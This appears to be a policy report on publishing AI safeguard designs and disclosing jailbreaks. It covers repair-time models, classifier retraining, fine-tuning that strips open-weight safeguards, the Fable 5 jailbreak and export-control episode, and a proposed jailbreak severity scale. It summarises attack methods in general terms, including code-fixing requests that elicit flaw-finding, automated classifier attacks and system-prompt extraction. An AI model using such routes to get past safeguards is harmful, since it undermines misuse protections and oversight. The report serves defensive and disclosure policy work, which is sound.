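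Shevlane and Dafoe's warning about software rests mainly on another kind of misuse, which exploits social habits. For example, criminals had used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting familiar voices. Because AI misuse often works this way, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. But they were mostly discussing research that gives people a new ability, such as generating text. A paper about a safeguard doesn't do that, and the developer owns the system that needs fixing. So neither their conclusion nor those of software security can simply be applied to safeguards.

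### A simple model of exposure

Suppose a safeguard on a hosted model holds for T days before attackers break it, and the developer then takes F days to repair it. After the repair, the cycle starts again. Each cycle lasts T + F days and attackers can get through on F of them, so the exposed share of time in the long run is

F / (T + F) = 1 / (1 + T/F)

Exposure depends only on the ratio of T to F, so publication lowers exposure if it shortens repairs by a larger proportion than it shortens the time to a break. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

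| Case | T (days) | F (days) | Exposed share | Breaks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret design | 60 | 20 | 25% | 4.6 |
| Published, repairs twice as fast | 40 | 10 | 20% | 7.3 |
| Published, break-even point | 40 | 13.3 | 25% | 6.8 |
| Published, repairs no faster | 40 | 20 | 33% | 6.1 |

In this example, publication cuts the time to a break by a third, so it has to cut repair time by more than a third to leave the public less exposed.

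The last column shows why exposure isn't the same as harm. With faster repairs, publication lowers the exposed share from 25% to 20% but raises the number of breaks from 4.6 to 7.3 a year. If an attacker can do irreversible damage in one afternoon, each break is a separate chance of disaster, and publication makes things worse. If the attacker needs two weeks of help, publication looks much better than the exposed share suggests, because a 10-day repair leaves too little time to finish, whereas a 20-day repair leaves enough for anyone who starts in the first six days.

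The model also treats a safeguard as equally strong after every repair, though a developer may learn from each break, and it leaves out the harmless requests that a hurried fix may block. It treats every break as total and assumes that attackers have no other AI model to use.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer and colleagues build a fuller model of attacks by novices. They estimate how long people will persist in trying to cause large-scale harm, how their chance of success grows with that time, and how much time the safeguards add. They then simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit, because novices need time to make progress. A developer that responds within a month would therefore act in time to prevent this.

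Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts, which seems optimistic. They say a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave that case as an open problem.

### How fast developers can repair a safeguard

In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed "rapid response", suggesting that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind quickly instead of relying on a defense that never breaks. In their best method, a language model takes one successful jailbreak and writes up to 1,000 variants in the same style for other harmful requests. The developer then retrains its input classifier on the variants.

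Peng and colleagues tested this on three models with six kinds of attack. After the classifier had learned from one example of each kind, the success rate of further attacks of the same kind fell by 99.6% on average. The rate fell by 93.6% for altered versions that the classifier hadn't seen, such as an attack that switched to a different code. Much of the reduction came from the extra variants, since attacks succeeded about 12% of the time without them, compared with 1.3% with the full set.

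The researchers had chosen the altered versions in advance, so no attacker was responding to the repaired classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how a rapid response system works may design attacks around it, so publishing the repair method could slow repairs.

Other work also suggests that developers need to keep updating their classifiers. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that the filter LlamaGuard-8B caught 72% of plainly harmful prompts but only 12% to 50% of the same prompts in three disguises it hadn't been trained on. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks, and the share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. In a test with a stricter limit on false alarms, retraining the detector every week on its own labels, with no new human ones, cut the misses from 4% to 0.3%. This works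 only while jailbreaks change gradually. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or didn't adapt to it, so their result doesn't show how well weekly retraining works once a detector's design is public.

The best figures from real use come from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that retrains Sangfor's classifier to stop a new threat in 16 to 24 hours. This takes about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Sangfor's staff had been handling three or four new threats a month, and in two months the system dealt with 14 out of 15 without their help. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor. The system needs at least 30 examples of a threat and confirmation from staff before it starts, so the 16 to 24 hours probably leave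 out the time before anyone noticed the threat.

Software vendors take much longer. A November 2026 review of AI and software flaws, also titled *SoK*, sampled 1,417 reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. The median time from report to released fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The deadline may give vendors little reason to finish sooner, so these times don't purely measure how hard the flaws are to fix. Still, Shevlane and Dafoe's contrast seems reversed for speed, since a developer can retrain a hosted classifier in a day without waiting for users to install anything.

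Their contrast holds up better on whether fixes are complete. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact prompts that circulate widely. The underlying technique often still works when the prompt is reworded. An attacker can also build on one success. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that the British institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to long tasks within days.

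A developer can try to block all related attacks, but a broader fix tends to block harmless requests more often, as happened when Anthropic repaired Fable 5. OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing, which stops old attacks from returning but doesn't cover attacks nobody has found yet.

Companies disagree with outside researchers about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but Google has said that such problems require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Both could be right if blocking one technique takes a day but removing the underlying weakness takes years. Developers could help settle the question by publishing how long each fix took and how many related attacks it stopped.

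None of these studies compares repairs to published and unpublished safeguards, so there is no direct evidence that publication makes repairs faster. If a repair takes 20 days and retraining takes only one of them, the other 19 pass before the developer hears of the break or decides to act. Publication could shorten that delay by getting more people to examine the safeguard and report breaks to the developer. It can do little to speed up retraining, because the staff who do it already know the safeguard's design.

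### Models that nobody can recall

The exposure model works only if the developer can repair the safeguard. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that nobody can roll back every copy of an open-weight model after release. F is then infinite. Once someone breaks the safeguard, that version stays exposed permanently, and a better safeguard protects only the next release.

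Developers of these models also have fewer safeguards to choose from. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains that developers can't limit access once the weights are public, and that anyone who runs the model directly can bypass outside controls on requests and answers. That leaves safeguards inside the model, which attackers can often remove with a little more training.

A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to undo methods meant to resist such training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes attacks on unlearning that needed as few as ten unrelated examples. One explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues quote from earlier work, is that this kind of training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

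Secrecy does little to protect safeguards built into the weights of downloadable models, because anyone who downloads the model can attack them in private. Publishing the method reveals comparatively little more. Publication helps most before the model is released, when outsiders can attack the method on a small or harmless model and the developer can still change it.

Timing matters especially for the data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues propose, because a developer has to know about it before training begins. Their method removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Other researchers have trained certain abilities into separate modules that a developer can leave out of the public release, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that this has worked only at small scale so far.

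The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may also use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed models, where monitoring would make a direct search harder. A company that keeps its hosted model's safeguard secret but releases the weights of a similar model may therefore help attackers more than if it had published a paper on the safeguard.

### Whether other developers use published defenses

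Publishing a defense can help every developer that needs one. Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard that models should resist common ready-made jailbreaks seeking help with weapons and cyberattacks. They say developers could meet it with defenses that are already public and used by several leading companies. Their recommendations include separate filters for requests and answers, monitors that read the model's reasoning or activations, and training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet the standard in July 2026.

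There is some evidence that published methods spread. OpenAI added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse, months after Anthropic and Google described theirs, though OpenAI may have developed the idea independently. The borrowing is clearer in testing, where Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers paper helped outsiders test four companies' models. Timm and colleagues followed the paper's method to make their checklists for grading answers.

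But a published description isn't enough to produce a strong safeguard. Anthropic's paper had been public for 17 months when FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5. Google had recommended activation classifiers for Gemini, so ignorance of the method can't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's result. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, which requires money and staff. Publication helps most when it removes an obstacle. For example, Anthropic's second paper showed how to run classifiers with very little extra computation, which matters to a company that had rejected them as too expensive.

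Even slow adoption of published defenses could protect the public, because attackers can choose the weakest model that meets their needs. In Davies's comparison, the latest models took between about 30 minutes and five hours to break. Suppose the strongest model's developer published its defense, and this cut the time needed to break that model from five hours to three but helped the weakest model's developer raise its time from 30 minutes to two hours. An attacker who could use either model would then need two hours instead of 30 minutes.

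The result reverses if only the strongest model can do what the attacker wants. The attacker's time then falls from five hours to three, and better defenses on other models don't help. Publication is therefore easiest to justify when several companies' models have the same dangerous ability, and hardest when one model is well ahead. A developer in the lead could wait to publish a method until its rivals catch up. It may still publish less than would be best for the public, since it is harmed by any extra breaks while its competitors get much of the benefit.

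### The case for secrecy

Supporters of secrecy can accept all of this and still reasonably object that some harms are irreversible. If one successful jailbreak could help someone start an epidemic, even a repair made within a day may come too late, so the developer's main task is to make breaks rare. Members of the public can report a jailbreak without knowing how the safeguard works. Developers can also share their methods privately. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged for its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share information under an agreement. On this view, secrecy keeps most of the benefits of publication without helping attackers.

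This argument is strong when publication would make breaks much more frequent. But if even one break would be intolerable, secrecy isn't enough either. The British institute's automated attack needed to know only whether the system blocked each attempt, and a safeguard that few outsiders have examined may have flaws its developer doesn't know about. In such cases, the developer has a better reason to restrict the dangerous ability to vetted users than to rely on secrecy, because that restriction works even when its design is public.

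Private sharing also leaves out people who could help or who need the information, including small companies that build on open-weight models and researchers nobody thought to invite. And secrecy makes it harder for users to object to bad decisions. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew a policy that covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, a day after the model's launch, after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The critics could challenge the policy only because they had learned of it, though it wasn't a defense against weapons or cyberattacks.

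Secrecy is easiest to justify for the details that help attackers most, such as thresholds, weights and unrepaired breaks, because other defenders can often do little with them. For instance, an activation classifier trained on one company's model won't normally work on another's, because the two models represent information differently. Secrecy is harder to justify for a classifier that reads text, since a small company could run it without changes. Such companies can use OpenAI's open-weight filter GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B as a ready-made defense, but the agents in *Claudini* also had a copy to attack, and they wrote algorithms that got past it more often than the human-designed ones did.

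## Reporting a jailbreak: to whom, when and in what detail

Developers have good reason to keep an unrepaired break secret, but they can't repair it until somebody tells them. The finder has to decide whom to tell, when, and how much to reveal. Software researchers have mostly settled on coordinated disclosure, but people who find jailbreaks have no settled practice yet. In June 2026, a report about a jailbreak led to the withdrawal of a model three days after its release.

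### The Fable 5 episode

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations. Soon after, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards on cyber and chemistry topics. Pliny also posted what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that some of the posted answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that others contained only general information that was already public.

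Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were also testing Fable 5 that week and found a way to make it identify software flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model, including those of other companies.

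Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An administration official said that officials spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic at first refused to do anything, which a source close to Anthropic denies.

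The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. A US official said the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The National Security Agency and the testing centre CAISI judged the changes inadequate and asked for more. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

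The model came back with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and these then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Sangfor's experience suggests a company can retrain a classifier in about a day, so the repair may account for only a small part of the 18 days between the order and its lifting.

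### Three accounts of how serious the bypass was

Administration officials said the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). One official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. On that view, what mattered was that someone had got past the barrier around a stronger model, whether or not a weaker one could reproduce Amazon's results.

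Anthropic judged the bypass by its output, which identified a few simple, already known flaws and included code showing how to exploit one of them, all work that weaker models could also do. It argued that requiring every developer to recall a model over a narrow jailbreak would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for handling reports of software flaws, went further and denied that it was a bypass at all. Anthropic had privately shown her Amazon's paper, and she describes its tests in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws planted in it. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but fixed it when asked, and the researchers then took several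 manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the fixes. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and says that removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, which is a reason for some caution, though she says in an *Atlantic* article quoted by Willison (2026) that the company isn't paying her.

The code that Moussouris calls a test script may be the same code that Anthropic calls an exploit demonstration. A script that tests a repair has to attempt the attack and confirm that it fails. On a computer without the repair, the same script can show that the attack succeeds. A classifier can't determine the person's intended use from the script alone.

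Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about how much the technique could unlock. Flaws that a weaker model can find would turn up whether the technique unlocked only routine abilities or all of them. A better test would apply the technique to flaws that only a model as strong as Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparisons cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. The officials who told reporters that the technique unlocked everything gave no test results.

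The order is weak evidence of how severe the jailbreak was, because officials had other concerns. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said officials hadn't raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). If the evaluation began with Jassy's warning, the government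 had about a day to complete it.

Even CAISI's view is unclear. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", while the official quoted by Axios says CAISI found the first repairs inadequate. Both accounts may be true, since a safeguard can be strong in general and still fail against one technique.

Moussouris thought the final repair had proved her right. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she writes that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defense, and that most organizations whose requests get blocked will never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic's announcement gives a figure for the attacks blocked but not for the extra harmless requests blocked, so outsiders can't judge whether the added protection justified blocking them.

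### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft of one, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on scores on four axes:

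1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
2. Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
3. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
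4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is public, or so obvious that it might as well be, gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, can score 0.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the developer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which it can raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include that no repair is likely soon or that the jailbreak is much worse when combined with another.

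As a harmless example, suppose a restaurant chain instructs its cooking assistant not to reveal the chain's secret sauce recipes, and a customer spends months finding a prompt that extracts them. For this example, each axis runs from 0 to 4, and totals of 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 and 13–16 correspond to levels 1 to 4. These cut-offs and the scores below are invented.

| Situation | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total | Level |
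|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer tells only the chain | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| The customer posts the prompt online | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| The recipes are already in a cookbook | 0 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | 0 | 0 |

The prompt and the assistant's answers are the same in all three cases. Posting the prompt raises the level because more people can use it, and the cookbook lowers it to zero because nobody needs the prompt any more.

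Anthropic illustrates the second point with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's severity can therefore fall without any repair if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

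The discoverability axis makes sense as a measure of immediate risk, but it may give a privately reported jailbreak a lower score, and so a slower response, than one posted publicly. A finder whose private report goes unanswered can therefore make the jailbreak more urgent by publishing it. The developer can then point out that the finder's decision to publish made it more severe. One way to avoid this would be to score each jailbreak twice, as it stands and as if it were public, and to set the repair deadline by the higher score.

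Anyone who gives a technique a low discoverability score also assumes that nobody else will find it, but attackers often exploit software flaws long before the public hears of them. Even if the reporter has kept the technique confidential, criminals may already have it.

The scale would not have settled the argument over Fable 5 either. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding gave no capability gain and would be CJS-0. If it unlocked the model's full cyber abilities, as officials said, it would score very high on capability gain and breadth. A plain request to fix code is also easy to make and easy to think of, so the finding might have reached CJS-4. The two sides would have had to agree on the capability gain before the other scores mattered, but they would have known which experiment to run.

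### Lessons from scoring software flaws

Software security has used a similar system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for nearly two decades. It rates flaws from 0 to 10, and many organizations used the scores to decide what to repair first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that this worked badly, because a score describes how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected computer matters. It cites research finding that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a decision procedure that considers more of the circumstances.

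CJS leaves out some of the same circumstances. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot, but none of the four axes measures what the model is connected to. The developer often doesn't know this, since its customers decide what access to give the model.

Security teams have partly filled the gap with a second score, from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The system uses attack data from several security companies. A jailbreak equivalent would be harder to build, because most records of attacks on a hosted model are in its developer's private logs, and there may be no record of attacks on a downloaded model.

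*Resilient Cyber* also objects to developers owning the scale that rates their own failures, and would rather see the work merge with that of an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers jailbreaks and other problems such as poisoned training data. The article's writer discloses being a founding member of that project. The objection still has force, because Anthropic had a product offline and a strong interest in the outcome when it rated the Amazon finding as minor.

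### What to release, and when

The British institute that built the automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers told the companies early, then published the general method but withheld the code and some details. This appears to have delayed anyone trying to copy the attack, given how long it took to reproduce even with the institute's help. Meanwhile, other developers could follow the institute's advice on monitoring, which didn't depend on the withheld details.

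Pliny went public immediately, so Anthropic had no time to respond privately, and the public was still unsure what had happened. The supposed system prompt didn't make this clearer, because Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and doesn't treat revealing one as a security problem.

Amazon's researchers kept the technique private, but this also had a drawback: the public heard about the jailbreak through leaks and competing statements. More than a hundred security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to Techzine. When Moussouris described the letter, she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. The signers may well have been right, but they were relying on her account and their general knowledge of such models.

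Someone who finds a jailbreak can keep the technique private and still have an outside tester, trusted by both the finder and the developer, check the claim and publish a verdict. The public would then learn how severe the jailbreak is without learning how to do it. The tester may need domain experts and access to the developer's logs.

If the finder wants to prove later that they had the technique first, they can post a hash of the write-up, a short string calculated from its text. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work out a long document from its hash. A short prompt needs some random text added before it is hashed, or people could test guesses against the hash. After the repair, the finder publishes the document and anyone can check that its hash matches the one posted. This shows that the finder had the write-up by the date they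 posted the hash, but not that the technique worked.

### Why the software procedure fits poorly

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a vendor can fix the flaw, that the finder knows which vendor to tell, and that everyone can see whether the fix worked. These assumptions are less likely to hold for jailbreaks.

No single patch removes a jailbreak the way one can remove a software flaw, and a complete repair may be impossible. *Resilient Cyber* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Repairs can still be useful, because the proof doesn't establish how long an attacker needs to find the next prompt. But since a complete fix may never come, someone who finds a jailbreak can't sensibly wait for one before publishing.

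The finder may also need to tell several companies, because techniques often work on more than one model. Old techniques can also work on new models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the bounty programme 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on the day of its release. The count was 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, so Anthropic had blocked most of the old techniques. The suspension cut the testing short, and 0DIN expected to find more. The figures come from a company that sells this kind of knowledge, and the counts don't measure how much harm each jailbreak could do.

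Telling every affected developer increases the risk of a leak. If each of 20 companies has a 2% chance of leaking the technique before the repairs are finished, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. The finder also has to decide when to publish. Suppose four developers block the technique within a week and a fifth takes two months. Publishing after a week exposes the fifth company's users, while waiting two months keeps everyone else from studying the problem during that time. Nobody can recall open-weight models after their release, so there may never be a date when every copy is fixed.

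The same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, because models usually generate text partly at random. If a jailbreak works 10% of the time, a developer who tries it ten times has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of seeing no successes, and may then dismiss a genuine report. A useful report therefore needs the number of attempts and successes, the model version, the settings and the date.

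Repairs are also hard to verify because a jailbreak may work only some of the time. If a prompt fails ten times in a row after a repair, the finder can conclude with 95% confidence only that it works less than about 26% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, and sending 300 forbidden requests may get the finder's account banned. The finder therefore needs the developer's permission to keep testing.

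Even a low success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. This calculation may not apply to Anthropic's figure of over 99%, because the remaining cases could be particular prompts that always get through. Anthropic also says the answers in those cases aren't detailed enough to be useful. Account monitoring would probably detect someone who triggered the classifier 99 times.

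### Bounties and shared channels

Paying for reports gives finders a reason to go to the developer first. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, the company promises to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity. That promise doesn't cover less severe jailbreaks, which will probably make up most reports, and their finders also need to know when to expect an answer.

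The programme covers only one kind of harm on one developer's model. Someone whose technique works on five companies' models would have to report it to each company separately, under that company's rules, and the companies may judge its severity differently. Bounties also tend to reward the first report of a technique rather than the slow work of checking whether it still works on the next model. 0DIN already had its 11 jailbreaks before Fable 5 came out. If a developer let programmes like 0DIN test their collections on a new model before launch, it could fix the failures before anyone was exposed.

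The software industry solved part of this problem with coordinators such as CERT/CC, which can pass a finder's report to every affected vendor. The AI industry has parts of a similar system. The Frontier Model Forum has an information-sharing agreement, but it covers only the Forum's members. An executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. It has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to give it the new safeguards built in response, so that officials can test them independently.

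After June, though, reporting a jailbreak to the government carries consequences that the finder can't control. Jassy raised concerns about every leading model, but the government restricted only Anthropic's. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. A company could report a jailbreak of a competitor's model partly in the hope of getting that model suspended. An independent researcher who wants a flaw fixed without millions of people losing a useful model may decide not to tell officials.

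An agreed severity scale could reduce that risk if it bound the government as well as developers. Officials might agree not to order a suspension for a jailbreak rated below CJS-3, and to send the developer their evidence with any order. Someone other than the developer, the reporter or the agency giving the order would have to score the jailbreak quickly, since in June about 24 hours passed between Jassy's call and the Commerce Department's letter.

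## What developers publish about their safeguards and what the law asks

Someone who finds a possible jailbreak needs to know what the developer meant to block before reporting it. In July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed description of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block. The European Union and California now require the largest developers to publish some information about their safeguards, though companies may leave out details if publishing them would weaken the safeguards.

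### Five developers compared

By November 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta had each published a safety framework, a document that explains how the company judges whether a model is too dangerous to release and what protection it needs. The framework versions in the table come from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The levels of disclosure run from the existence of a safeguard (1) to its known breaks (5).

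| Developer | Safety framework in late 2025 | Detailed account of a misuse safeguard | Example of a published break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Papers on two generations of Constitutional Classifiers (level 3) | Its own account of how people beat the 2025 demo |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | GPT-5.6 system card (level 3), weights of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B (level 4) | Its own report that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks |
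| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Paper on activation classifiers for Gemini (level 3) | FAR.AI's search against Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | The framework itself (levels 1 and 2) | FAR.AI's search against Grok 4.5 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | Weights of its LlamaGuard filters (level 4) | *AdaptiveGuard*'s tests of LlamaGuard-8B |

The two entries at level 4 are filters that the companies offer to other developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published the weights or thresholds of the classifiers that guard their own hosted models.

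Developers that publish more about their safeguards don't reliably have stronger ones, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's poor result in FAR.AI's July test showed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published at length and did well in that test, but a company that spends heavily on safeguards also has more to write about.

Anthropic and OpenAI also report breaks that testers found before launch, which outsiders could not otherwise have learned about. These reports are at level 5 only in a weak sense, because they disclose that a break exists, and sometimes its general type, but not the prompt.

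### What Fable 5's classifiers block

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from most to least dangerous, and also lists some topics that its cyber classifiers don't cover. "Dual use" work is work that both attackers and defenders do.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software, attacks on internet routing | Block everything |
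| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, security assessments of industrial or payment systems, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, reading logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, so any block is probably a mistake |
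| Out of scope | Scams without malware, cheating in games, web scraping, stealing from cryptocurrency wallets | Leave to other classifiers, or allow |

Anthropic prohibits some uses because they help attackers far more than defenders, although defenders regularly do some of the same things. It considers high-risk dual use legitimate when the user has permission, so it plans to block such use only until it can better confirm who is asking.

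Honest users benefit most from the list. Suppose a hospital's IT manager is investigating a break-in. She can expect Fable 5 to help her read the logs and study the malware the intruder left behind, but to refuse if she asks for a tool to test how far an intruder could spread through the network. Without the list, she wouldn't know whether a refusal was intended or a mistake worth reporting.

The list is less useful for work near the boundary between what is allowed and what is blocked. She can't predict how the classifiers will treat low-risk work, because Anthropic allows some of it and blocks the rest as a safety margin. She also can't know before looking for a flaw whether other models would miss it, and which flaws they miss changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. Because the list includes no error rates, she can't tell how often the classifiers block benign work by mistake.

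The boundary can also move for other reasons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a post-launch change that allows many more benign biology requests. The biology classifier still blocks dual-use content, whereas the cybersecurity classifiers allow some low-risk dual-use work.

Rival developers can copy the categories and the reasoning, which saves them some work on their own policies. They would still have to build a classifier that can tell the categories apart, and Anthropic's technical papers are more useful for that. Outside testers gain more, because they can write sample requests for each category and count how many the classifiers get wrong. A developer that publishes no such list can always claim afterwards that it never meant to block a given request. Anthropic can still dispute some apparent errors, because it says the classifiers may change and because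 no result for a single low-risk request would clearly count as a failure.

Attackers can learn from the list which harmless tasks they might imitate and which subjects the cybersecurity classifiers don't cover. They could find out much of this by testing requests, but every blocked request risks drawing attention to their account. The list reduces that risk, though probably only a little. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify flaws by asking it to fix code, weeks before Anthropic published the list, which puts fixing known flaws in the benign category. Anthropic also doesn't say which out-of-scope topics its other classifiers block. It published a description for readers, which is probably less useful to an attacker than the exact text of a filter's rules, the detail that helped attackers most in Uber's test.

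### What companies must publish

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most advanced models. The duties began on August 2, 2025, and enforcement followed a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta isn't on the list, so it has to show compliance another way.

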